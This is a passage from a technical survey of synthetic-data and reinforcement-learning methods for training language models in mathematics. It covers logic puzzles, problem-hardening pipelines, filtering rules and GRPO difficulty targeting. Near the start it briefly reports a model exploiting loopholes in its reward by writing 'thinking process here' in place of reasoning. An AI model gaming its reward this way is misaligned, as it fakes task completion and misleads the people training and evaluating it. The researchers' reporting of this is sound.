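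Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, with 3 to 7 characters. They had to revise the reward several times because the model exploited loopholes in it, such as writing "thinking process here" instead of any thinking. With the final version, accuracy rose from 19% to 89% on average, and from 1% to 67% on puzzles with eight characters, a size not used in training.

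On mathematics, Xie and colleagues report gains of 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% on the AMC, the easier contest that leads to AIME. These gains are relative, so a model that went from 4% to 9% would also have improved by 125%. The average response also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, so much of the improvement may come from working for longer. However, Xie and colleagues warn against treating length as the cause. In a comparison run with other settings, responses kept getting longer but accuracy didn't improve.

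*SynLogic* extends the approach from one kind of puzzle to 35, including Sudoku, ciphers and Minesweeper. Liu and colleagues set each task's range of difficulty by testing existing models. The upper limit was the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. At the lower limit, ordinary chat models solved some puzzles but no more than half. They made every task easier for a 7-billion-parameter model, but dropped eight that it still never solved in training.

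Their results depend a lot on the comparison one picks:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 0.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3% | 76.4% |
| Base model after SynLogic training | 10.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Base | 4.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10.0% | 82.2% |
| Base model after SynLogic training | 19.6% | 82.0% |

The base models have had no training in answering questions, so almost anything that teaches them to lay out a solution and finish it helps them a lot. The Instruct versions are a tougher comparison because the Qwen developers had already trained them to follow instructions. Compared with those versions, puzzle training does no better on MATH-500 but clearly better on AIME, at least for the larger model. This is the reverse of what one would expect if puzzles only helped with easy problems.

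The AIME gain from puzzles mostly disappears when the training also includes mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on a mixture of mathematics and code, with and without the puzzles, for the same number of updates. Adding the puzzles raised the AIME score from 34.5% to 35.8%, which is less than half a problem, although the model trained with puzzles also saw less mathematics in those updates. The puzzles had a much larger effect on a benchmark of difficult logic tasks, raising the score from 18.5% to 28.6%.

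Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their own puzzles in two ways. With reinforcement learning on about 74,000 puzzles, it went from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 and from 6.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. With supervised fine-tuning on 3,574 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, it reached 20.0% and 13.3%. A small number of solutions from a much stronger teacher therefore did at least as well as reinforcement learning on about twenty times as many puzzles, so it is hard to say how much the puzzles themselves contributed. The model's starting score on AIME 2024 was 13.3% here but 6.3% in the SynLogic tests. That difference between laboratories, about two problems out of 30, is as large as most of the gains in this area.

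### Having agents write the generators

Writing 35 generators by hand is slow. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), describes SSLogic, a system in which language-model agents do this work. It expanded 400 families of logic task to 953, each with its own generator and verifier. The agents change the rules of a task as well as its numbers.

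An agent can write a faulty task and a verifier with the same fault. SSLogic therefore takes the majority answer from several independently written solvers for each task. Other agents then see only the text of the problem and have to solve it by writing code. The system accepts a task if at least three out of five get the majority answer. In a sample of 100 tasks, 55 passed. The average cost per accepted family was $1.18, and 88% of the spending went on the checks. These checks are a much stronger filter than asking a model whether a problem looks valid, although they probably favour tasks that are easy to solve with code.

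To test whether the new tasks were better or just more numerous, the team had the agents develop 30 puzzle types from Enigmata, an independent collection. They then trained Qwen3-8B Base separately on about 8,800 original puzzles and about 8,800 developed ones, for 240 updates each. Training on the developed puzzles gave 16.4% on AIME 2025, against 11.5% for the originals. The advantage was smaller on AIME 2024 (23.4% against 21.3%) and almost zero on HMMT, while the originals did slightly better on MATH-500. Across five mathematics tests, the developed puzzles raised the average by 1.6 points. The gain on AIME 2025, 4.9 points or about one and a half problems, was the largest of the five.

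Response length also complicates the team's main comparison, between the original 400 families and the expanded set. Training on the expanded set led to longer responses and used about 20% more tokens. When the team compared the models after equal numbers of tokens, roughly half of the expanded set's advantage remained.

They also tried adding puzzles to real mathematics, using AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The scores after 240 updates were:

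| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AIME problems | 26.5% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Old AIME problems and SSLogic | 29.7% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Old AIME problems, SSLogic and ARC-AGI | 18.4% | 14.7% | 11.2% |

In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Adding these puzzles to the training data wiped out the benefit of the other puzzles and lowered the AIME 2024 score to about 8 points below that from training on AIME problems alone. The model's solutions also stopped getting longer as training went on. This fits the explanation from Liu and colleagues, who think that ARC puzzles reward a quick guess at the pattern and that the model carried this habit over to problems that need careful working. Whatever the cause, the result shows that not every puzzle with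 a verifier is good practice for mathematics.

The results above are for models with a lot of room to improve. The team also trained the version of Qwen3-8B that its developers had already trained to reason at length, which starts at 71.7% on AIME 2024 and 63.2% on AIME 2025. It scored 74.1% and 65.5% after SSLogic training, and 74.3% and 62.9% after training on the original 400 families. The new tasks were therefore hardly better than the old ones for this stronger model.

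### Gains at middle difficulty

Wong and colleagues examined which problems a model newly learns to solve, which an average over several tests can't show. They trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle (Sudoku, nonograms, cryptarithms, magic squares, zebra puzzles, graph connectivity, and knights and knaves), moving to harder puzzles as its accuracy passed set thresholds. Then they sorted mathematics problems by a difficulty rating and compared the model's accuracy on them before and after the puzzle training.

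The gains were largest on problems rated 5 to 7.5. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on easy problems (1 to 3.5) and on the hardest (8 to 9).

Wong and colleagues' explanation is that medium-difficulty problems require the skills the puzzles teach, such as ruling out possibilities and chaining deductions together. Easy problems need only recall and simple arithmetic, which the model could already do, and puzzle training may even lead it to overcomplicate them. The hardest problems often depend on a special trick, like an unusual inequality or a clever geometric construction, which Sudoku doesn't teach. They add that the results for the highest-rated problems are noisy because there are few of them.

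There is a duller explanation for part of the pattern. In the Rasch model from item response theory, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose training raises a model's ability by half a point across the board:

| Difficulty relative to the model's starting ability | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points below | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 points |
| Equal | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
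| 3 points above | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 points |

The gain is largest on problems of middle difficulty even though the model has improved equally at everything. This peak is therefore weak evidence that puzzles teach a skill that only those problems need.

The flat results at the highest difficulty are more informative. Wong and colleagues describe their gains as relative, and the hardest problems in this example have the largest relative gain, about 60%. A general rise in ability should therefore have shown up at the highest difficulty, if the sample was large enough to detect it. The flat results give some support to the view that puzzles help a model use what it knows but do little for problems that need something it doesn't know.

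The gains are not very solid, though. The average across seven mathematics tests rose by 3.66 points, from 44.51% to 48.17% (the 8.22% in the paper's summary is the relative increase). More than half of that comes from one test, based on the 2024 Gaokao, where the score rose from 32.97% to 47.25%. AIME 2024 went from four correct answers to six, and AMC 2023 also improved. The other four scores hardly changed, with MATH rising by 0.9 points and GSM8K, OlympiadBench and a university-level set falling slightly. When Wong and colleagues trained on one puzzle type at a time, the AIME score ranged from three correct answers (Sudoku, nonograms or zebra puzzles) to six (knights and knaves), with no obvious reason why some puzzles helped and others hurt.

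### Search and checking without new mathematics

It makes sense that training on knights and knaves puzzles helps with mathematics. Solving the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver means making an assumption, following it until something contradicts it, then going back and trying the alternative. Much of competition mathematics similarly involves splitting a problem into cases, eliminating most of them and checking what is left. A model that knows the relevant algebra but stops after one attempt, or never checks its result, could improve a lot from this kind of practice.

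However, the puzzles don't contain the ideas that olympiad problems need. For example, logic grids don't teach a model to replace a pair of numbers with a smaller pair, which is the key step in the 1988 olympiad problem. If that idea was in the model's original training data, better search might help the model find it. Otherwise, puzzles are unlikely to help.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested this account more closely than anyone else here. They took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and trained it only on four kinds of grid puzzle. First it imitated correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. Then came reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that copes better with very long responses. For the mathematics tests, they drew 32 attempts at each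 problem. OlymMATH-Hard is a set of 100 olympiad-level problems:

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard pass@32 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

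The imitation stage produced by far the largest change on AIME. Its training data contained no mathematics but did include reasoning from a much stronger model, so the change is partly due to that model. On the olympiad problems, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32) but barely changed the share solved in a single attempt (pass@1). This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the model had become better at searching for solutions but not at choosing the right approach from the start.

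To see how the reasoning had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split each response into short passages and used a classifier to label them with categories such as computing, checking, hypothesising and backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model hardly ever hypothesised or backtracked. After training to imitate puzzle solutions, it averaged 2.0 hypotheses and 0.41 backtracks per response. Reinforcement learning then reduced these averages to 0.6 and 0.08, while computing and checking increased. Unbroken runs of computing and checking roughly doubled in length.

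Plain reinforcement learning on puzzles seems to strengthen checking but weaken part of the search, probably because the model gets good at the training puzzles. Once its first approach is usually right, trying alternatives rarely helps, and the reward favours responses that don't backtrack. On an olympiad problem the first approach is usually wrong, and a model that has stopped backtracking will keep pursuing it.

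The novelty bonus is meant to prevent this. It gives extra reward only to correct puzzle solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning began. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its earlier level, and pass@32 on the olympiad problems rose from 29% to 36%.

The evidence that the first two changes caused the third is thin. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, and the other solved 9 that it missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time. Only three of the bonus model's 24 successful attempts on those 16 problems contained the sequences of hypothesising and backtracking that Maniparambil and colleagues were looking for. That is a higher rate than among the failed attempts (8 out of 488), but the other 21 successes came about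 some other way.

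## Language models that write harder problems

A language model is trained on far more mathematics than a puzzle generator contains. Researchers can therefore ask it for a problem that needs the Chinese remainder theorem or an unusual inequality without first writing a program for that kind of problem. But they then have no program to work out the answer, and the problem may not have an answer.

The approach dates from 2023, when Evol-Instruct used a language model to rewrite instructions over several rounds and make them more demanding, for example by adding a condition. WizardMath applied this to mathematics the same year and added reinforcement learning. Early methods mostly started from problems in GSM8K and MATH. *SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker AMD, argues that the new problems were rarely much harder than the originals.

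### Two rounds of hardening

Manem and colleagues call their rewriting step Difficulty Hiking. They give DeepSeek-R1 a problem, its solution and its difficulty rating, along with a theorem from the same branch of mathematics and a concept from a randomly chosen branch. The new problem must depend on the theorem without naming it, need at least two or three non-obvious intermediate steps, and have a single whole number as its answer.

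They ran only one round, but the step can be repeated. Here is an invented example that starts from an easy question:

> What remainder does 2¹⁰ leave on division by 7?

Since 1,024 is 146 × 7 + 2, the answer is 2. A first round might ask for a pattern instead of a single calculation:

> For how many whole numbers n from 1 to 2,100 does 2ⁿ leave a remainder of 1 on division by 7?

The powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 and so on. Every third n works, which makes 700. A second round could bring in square numbers and, without naming it, the Chinese remainder theorem:

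> For how many whole numbers n from 1 to 2,100 is 2ⁿ − n² divisible by 7?

The remainders of 2ⁿ repeat every 3 steps and those of n² every 7 steps (1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0). By the theorem, any 21 consecutive values of n include each pair of positions in the two cycles exactly once. Each of the three remainders of 2ⁿ equals the remainder of n² at two of the seven positions, so 6 of every 21 values work, and the answer is 600. The solution is still short, but the solver now has to see how two patterns combine.

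A third round could easily spoil the problem. For example, the model might add the condition that n² leaves a remainder of 3. No square does, so the answer would become zero, and the problem would be much easier even though it looks harder.

Manem and colleagues' published examples vary in quality. In one, the original problem asks, for an odd prime p, how many subsets of {1, 2, …, p − 1} have both a sum and a product divisible by p. The answer is zero, because a product of positive integers smaller than a prime is never divisible by that prime. Llama-3.3-70B, the model used to judge difficulty, rated the problem 1 out of 10. It gave a 6 to the rewritten version, which asks for subsets of {1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8} whose sum is divisible by 9 and whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. There are 64 subsets to try, and two of them work (the empty set and {2, 4, 5, 7}).

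In another example, the original problem is to find how many balls are in a bag, given the chances of drawing red ones. It has no unique answer, because any bag with equal numbers of red and blue balls fits. In DeepSeek-R1's replacement, each number from 1 to n is coloured red or blue, and the solver must find the smallest n for which every colouring contains four equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The new problem is hard but almost unrelated to the original, and its answer, 35, is a known result in combinatorics that a solver may simply remember.

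### Starting from concepts, hard problems or pairs

In *MathSmith*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025) generated problems from concepts instead of from existing problems. They collected about 11,000 concepts with short explanations from PlanetMath, an online encyclopedia. For each new problem, they drew five concepts at random and asked a model to combine at least two of them, using at least two of nine listed sources of difficulty, such as hidden conditions or misleading information. They trained Qwen3-8B to do this by imitating about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o.

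Reinforcement learning then pushes this problem writer towards questions with long solutions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solves each proposed problem five times. Apart from points for layout, the reward is

R = 0.7L + 0.3A

where L is the average length of the five solutions as a share of the maximum allowed, and A is 1 if more than half of the answers agree and 0 otherwise. A sound problem whose solutions use a quarter of the allowed length earns 0.175 + 0.3 = 0.475. A contradictory problem on which the solver runs to the limit every time, without settling on an answer, earns 0.7. A sound problem beats it only if its solutions use more than 57% of the allowed length.

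The writer did better in practice than this arithmetic suggests. The share of its problems that were properly formatted and led the solver to a valid answer rose from 71.5% after imitation to 95.4% after reinforcement learning. When the writer was rewarded for length but not for agreement, the share reached only 84.9%. Measured by solution length, the new problems are harder than recent AIME exams. In the conference version of the paper, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026) report average solution lengths of about 26,500 and 29,800 tokens for the two trained writers, compared with 17,500 to 21,700 for the AIME exams.

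*ScaleDiff* describes a simpler method, which trains the problem-writing model only on hard problems. AdaptThink, a model whose first token indicates whether a problem needs extended reasoning, marks 192,000 of 558,000 existing problems as difficult. Qwen3-8B Base then trains on the text of those problems, without their solutions, and learns to write similar ones. The method doesn't need a prompt that explains what makes a problem hard. AdaptThink marked about 88% of the new problems as difficult.

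The last approach merges two problems. *MathMixup* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs problems that are similar in content but different in difficulty. GPT-4o then uses each pair to write a new problem that is either harder than both or between them in difficulty.

Li and colleagues' showcase example of a harder problem doesn't work. One of the two problems it merges asks for complex numbers z such that 0, z and z³ are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The merged problem places n buoys at equally spaced points on the unit circle, starting at z = 1, and requires every buoy to have this property. But at z = 1, z³ is also 1, so there is no triangle, no value of n works, and the answer is zero. They list the merged problem's difficulty as 8.0, above both sources (7.0 and 4.0).

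Their example of an intermediate problem is worse. It asks how many arrangements of four points on the unit circle add up to zero without being equally spaced, ignoring rotations, but there are infinitely many. GPT-4o checked all the problems, and people checked a random 10%. Authors usually pick good examples to publish, so the collection probably contains many more problems with faults like these.

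### Finding answers without a program

The usual substitute for a program is agreement. A language model solves the problem several times, and the researchers drop it if the answers differ. This removes many faulty problems, but it also removes hard ones. Suppose a solver makes three attempts and its wrong answers never coincide:

| Chance that one attempt is right | All three agree | At least two agree |
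|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 97% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 30% | 3% | 22% |

The strict rule keeps most of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones. Wrong answers sometimes match, and then a wrong answer enters the training set as the correct one.

Manem and colleagues kept a problem only if two solutions from DeepSeek-R1 agreed, which left 17,578 of 23,437. After removing duplicates, they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct try the remaining problems and kept only the 57% it got wrong. This is a sensible way to find problems that are too hard for one model but not for a stronger one, but like any selection for low solve rates, it also concentrates errors. If 2% of the stored answers were wrong, the weaker model would hardly ever match them, so nearly all of those problems would be kept and would make up about 3.5% of the final set. The *ScaleDiff* pipeline has a similar filter but takes only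 one solution per problem, with no check for agreement, so it probably concentrates errors more.

Another option is to ask a language model whether a problem is solvable. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon-led study, tested this on MATH-500, a set of problems written by people. The filter, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, rejected 30% of them. The rejection rate was 14% at level 1, the easiest, and 49% at level 5 (66 of 134 problems). The filter seems to reject solvable problems because the model can't solve them itself.

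A reward model, which is trained to score solutions, can select the highest-scoring of several attempts, but that attempt will be wrong if all of them are.

Seegmiller and colleagues then measured what filtering does to training. They took 150,000 synthetic problems with three solutions each, applied six different rules, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on the results. The last column gives its score when every filtered set was cut to the same size:

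| Rule | Problems kept | MATH score | MATH score with 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Judged solvable, solution chosen by a reward model | 70,000 | 57.9% | 56.3% |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| No filter, first solution | 150,000 | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| Majority answer if there is one, otherwise first solution | 150,000 | 60.9% | 56.6% |

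The two rules that kept every problem did best. When the sets were the same size, all six rules gave results within a point of each other, so cleaner solutions helped only slightly. Discarding problems evidently hurt more than cleaner solutions helped, although a larger set also meant more training, because the student made five passes over whichever set it received.

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain a lot of good reasoning for a model to imitate. Wrong answers may do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a correct solution is penalised if it doesn't match the wrong stored answer.

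### Ten methods under the same conditions

Papers on new ways of writing problems usually differ in the problem writer, the solution writer, the student and the amount of data, so comparing their scores reveals little about which method is better. Seegmiller and colleagues held all of these as constant as they could while testing ten existing methods. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the problem writer for nearly all of the methods, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote one solution per problem, and DeepSeek-Math-7B was the student. Each method was meant to supply 150,000 problems, mostly based on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH.

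The methods fall into four groups:

- **Practice** methods produce more problems of the same kind. They paraphrase existing ones, imitate a few examples, or write new problems about the same key concept.
- **Complexity** methods make problems harder. In Suggester-Editor, a language model proposes changes that add reasoning steps and then carries them out. In Iterative Question Composing (IQC), the original problem becomes one part of a larger one.
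- **Robustness** methods ask about the same facts in a different way. Self-Verification and FOBAR, for example, give the answer and ask for one of the original numbers.
- **Free generation**, here a method called Question Fine-Tuning, lightly trains a mathematics model on existing problems and then lets it write new ones without a starting example.

| Training data | Group | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
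|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 64.2% | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| Seeded Key Concepts | Practice | 81.7% | 58.7% | 22.4% |
| Paraphrase | Practice | 81.2% | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| Key Concepts | Practice | 79.2% | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| Few-Shot | Practice | 81.9% | 57.2% | 23.1% |
| IQC | Complexity | 86.0% | 59.9% | 24.4% |
| Suggester-Editor | Complexity | 85.3% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| FOBAR | Robustness | 80.5% | 55.8% | 19.9% |
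| Self-Verification | Robustness | 82.7% | 57.9% | 23.4% |
| Ask Me Anything | Robustness | 83.2% | 56.4% | 23.7% |
| Question Fine-Tuning | Free generation | 79.0% | 57.5% | 23.6% |

FOBAR and Self-Verification ran out of distinct problems before reaching 150,000, so their scores are not quite comparable with the rest.

The complexity methods score highest on all three tests. On OlympiadBench they average 24.8%, compared with 22.7% for the practice methods and 5.3% for the base model. So about 17 points of the 19.5-point gain came from training on any of these datasets, even one made of paraphrases, and greater complexity added about two, if that difference is more than noise. The base model is a low starting point, but the practice methods also beat DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned version of it, which scores 13.8%, by about 9 points.

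Complexity also helped more on the easier tests, by 4.7 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. If harder problems mainly taught olympiad skills, the gains should be larger on the harder tests.

The two points may not come from harder mathematics. Seegmiller and colleagues also tested two methods of their own, including Distraction Insertion, which adds a misleading detail to a problem without changing its answer or the difficulty of the mathematics. The student trained on these problems scored 24.7% on OlympiadBench, between the scores for the two complexity methods. Perhaps both kinds of rewriting teach the student to read long problems carefully.

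The amount of data seems to matter at least as much. A blend of four methods scored 26.1% with 150,000 problems, 29.8% with a million, and 43.3% with 1.5 million, although the last increase in data lowered the MATH score from 68.3% to 67.7%. Half a million more problems of the same kind don't easily explain the jump from 29.8% to 43.3%.

### The headline gains and their baselines

The papers on individual methods report larger gains, but the size of those gains depends heavily on the baseline. Manem and colleagues' headline result is an advantage of 17.85 points on AIME 2025 over the next-best synthetic dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 carefully chosen problems, plus 500 of their own SAND-Math problems, and it scored 48.89%. With 500 problems from the older MetaMathQA instead, it scored 31.04%. But LIMO alone gave 44.50%, so adding MetaMathQA lowered the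 score, while adding SAND-Math raised it by 4.4 points. Adding 500 problems from OpenR1-Math, a collection of real problems, gave 47.71%.

The test of Difficulty Hiking is more informative. It compares 1,500 problems before and after hardening, with each set added to LIMO. The judge's average difficulty rating rose from 5.02 to 5.98. The AIME 2025 score, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, rose from 46.38% to 49.23%, a gain of a little less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Scores rose by 1.5 points on AIME 2024 and by one point on MATH-500.

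For each of the four methods, the fairest available baseline is similar data made without the extra difficulty:

| Method | Test | Baseline data | Baseline score | Score with harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAND-Math | AIME 2025 | Problems before hardening | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| MathSmith | OlympiadBench | NuminaMath | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| ScaleDiff | Average of five tests | Writer trained on problems of all difficulties | 50.4% | 55.3% |
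| MathMixup | OlympiadBench | MathFusion, an earlier merging method | 33.9% | 35.9% |

Three of the four differences are below three points. The MathSmith row is for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. That model beat the NuminaMath version by one problem on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025, but those scores seem to come from single attempts. The largest relative gain that Zhan and colleagues report, 18.1%, is a rise from 20.7% to 24.4% in a weaker student's average over three hard tests.

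*ScaleDiff* has the strongest evidence that harder problems help. In its main result, the average score rose from 59.2% to 65.9%, but with three times as much data. A separate experiment kept the number of problems equal, with 192,000 existing problems in each set. The average was 56.6% after training on difficult problems, 53.3% on a random selection and 45.1% on simple problems. The amount of training still differed, because the difficult problems had longer solutions, which gave the student model far more reasoning to imitate.

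### The solution writer's share

In all of these experiments, the student learned from solutions that another model wrote. In the *FLAMES* comparison, that model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 83.6% on MATH, while the student scored 36.2% before training. Whatever the type of problem, the student received up to 150,000 worked solutions from a much stronger model. This probably explains how training on paraphrased problems, which contain no new mathematics, could quadruple the student's OlympiadBench score.

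Seegmiller and colleagues tested this by replacing one writer at a time, with 50,000 Suggester-Editor problems in each case:

| Problem writer | Solution writer | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 85.1% | 49.3% |

Changing the model that wrote the problems lowered the MATH score by 1.5 points, and changing the model that wrote the solutions lowered it by 7.1. Both changes raised the GSM8K score slightly, perhaps because the student learned more easily from other DeepSeek models.

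They also took the 600,000 distinct problems in OpenMathInstruct-2, an existing dataset, and replaced the solutions with new ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The problems stayed the same, but the student's OlympiadBench score rose from 19.6% to 30.5%. This 10.9-point gain is about five times the advantage of the complexity methods over plain practice. New solutions aren't always better, however, since replacing those in another dataset, ScaleQuest, lowered the OlympiadBench score from 27.6% to 25.0%.

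Solutions written by a weak model can cancel the benefit of training on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions to the MathSmith problems, Qwen3-8B scored 43.8% on OlympiadBench after training, the same as with NuminaMath problems. Before any of this training, it had scored 51.0% without extended reasoning.

*ScaleDiff* reports a much smaller effect. Replacing a 235-billion-parameter solution writer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the average only from 56.6% to 55.6%. Both were Qwen3 models, and their solutions to the difficult problems were similar in length. The solution writer's size may therefore matter less than how it reasons and whether the student can follow that reasoning.

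Comparing two sets of problems means little unless the same model wrote the solutions to both. Manem and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write their solutions, while older sets such as MetaMathQA have much shorter solutions from earlier models. DeepSeek-R1's solutions probably account for a large part of the 17.85-point advantage.

### Difficulty against diversity

One way to avoid this confound is to have the student write its own solutions. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) at Google and Georgia Tech did this with Gemma-2-9B. They first fine-tuned it on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The larger Gemma-2-27B then wrote variations on those problems, and the student tried each one 16 times. The researchers kept the problems it solved 10% to 90% of the time and trained it on its successful attempts. The student's score on the MATH test rose from 38% to 47%.

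They then asked which problems are worth keeping when the training set size is fixed. From about 150,000 usable problems, each with one solution, they selected sets of 4,096 to 32,768 using different methods. One method selected for difficulty, measured by a low solve rate, and another for diversity, measured by how many different mathematical skills the problems covered.

Training on harder problems improved scores on MATH, the source of the original problems. With 32,768 training problems, a student scored more than 2.5 points higher when the average solve rate of the set was about 20% than when it was about 80%. Diversity barely improved the MATH score but helped on AIME. With 96 attempts at each problem, the student trained on the diverse set solved 25% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 19% for a student trained on a random set.

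The advantage on AIME became clear only with about 16 or more attempts. Maniparambil and colleagues found a similar pattern on olympiad problems after puzzle training. Selecting for both difficulty and diversity worked best overall. With 32,768 problems chosen this way, the student model scored 45.5% on MATH, within 1.5 points of the result from training on about 500,000 solutions.

The harder problems helped even though more of them were faulty. Havrilla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve a sample, and its answers disagreed with the stored ones more often on problems with lower solve rates. These faults seem to have been tolerable because the student model trained only on attempts that reached the stored answer.

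Havrilla and colleagues also tried to produce harder problems by having the problem-writing model start from the hardest and most varied of its own earlier problems. The student model then scored only 44% on MATH, against 47% when the problem-writing model always started from the original MATH problems. The researchers suspect that faulty problems were to blame. Such problems look hard, so the algorithm chooses them as starting points, and the new problems based on them tend to be faulty too. The method also produced fewer problems that the student could use. Writing many plain variations and selecting from them afterwards avoided both difficulties.

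## Matching difficulty to what the model can already solve

Havrilla and colleagues removed the problems that their student model almost never or almost always solved. The argument for a filter like this in reinforcement learning is that a model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail.

### Why GRPO favours middling solve rates

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and makes m independent attempts. All of them are correct with probability pᵐ, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that the group is mixed, and so carries any signal, is

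1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ

The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). With eight attempts:

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixed group | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.250 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.188 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.090 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.010 |

Both columns are symmetrical around 50%, so a problem that the model solves 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 5% of the time. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, increasing the attempts from 8 to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47%, but takes eight times the computation.

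Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, turned the variance into a limit on how much one update can achieve. They consider an update that raises the solve rate but pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the old model. Let g be the gradient of the solve rate (how fast it changes with each parameter) and F the Fisher information matrix (how fast the model's output probabilities change). The best possible update then improves the objective by about gᵀF⁻¹g / 2β. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, gᵀF⁻¹g is at most the variance of any unbiased estimate of the solve rate. The reward for a single attempt is such an estimate, so the improvement is at most

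p(1 − p) / 2β

By this formula, the upper limit on progress per update is about 25 times as high for a problem the model solves 50% of the time as for one it solves 1% of the time. The model may make less progress than the limit allows, for example on a yes-or-no question that it gets right half the time by guessing. The limit also applies only to the reward on the training problem itself, not to whether the practice helps on AIME.

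The analysis assumes the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the division, if one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. In an evenly split group, correct attempts get +1 and failures get −1. The squared advantages add up to 8 in both cases, so the division cancels much of the preference for a 50% solve rate. The main remaining factor is the chance that a group contains both correct and failed attempts, which is about 90% or higher for solve rates between 25% and 75%. A broad middle range of solve rates should therefore work nearly as well as an exact target.

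To test the target directly, Li and colleagues controlled each problem's solve rate with SEELE, a method that gives the model the first part of a written solution as a hint and lets it finish. The model makes 32 attempts in four rounds of eight. After each round, SEELE fits an S-shaped curve, borrowed from item response theory, that predicts the solve rate from the share of the solution revealed. It uses the curve to pick the hint length for the next round. By the third and fourth rounds, the solve rate was very close to the target.

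In training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with targets between 25% and 75%, the 50% target gave the best scores, and scores fell about equally on either side.

The exact target matters much less than having hints at all, though. Averaged over six mathematics tests, plain GRPO scored 24.2%, hints of random length scored 32.1%, and the full method scored 34.2%. Plain GRPO scored low partly because the training set consisted of 22,000 problems that the larger Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all eight attempts, so the small model can rarely have had a group with both correct and incorrect answers to learn from. The hints also included solution text written by DeepSeek-V3, which the small model was lightly trained to imitate.

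On harder tests, the full method raised the small model's AIME 2024 score from 1.8% with plain GRPO to 4.1%, and its OlympiadBench score from 11.1% to 19.9%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains over plain GRPO were smaller, from 23.9% to 25.8% on AIME and from 41.2% to 46.5% on OlympiadBench.

### RLVE: raising the level when the model is ready

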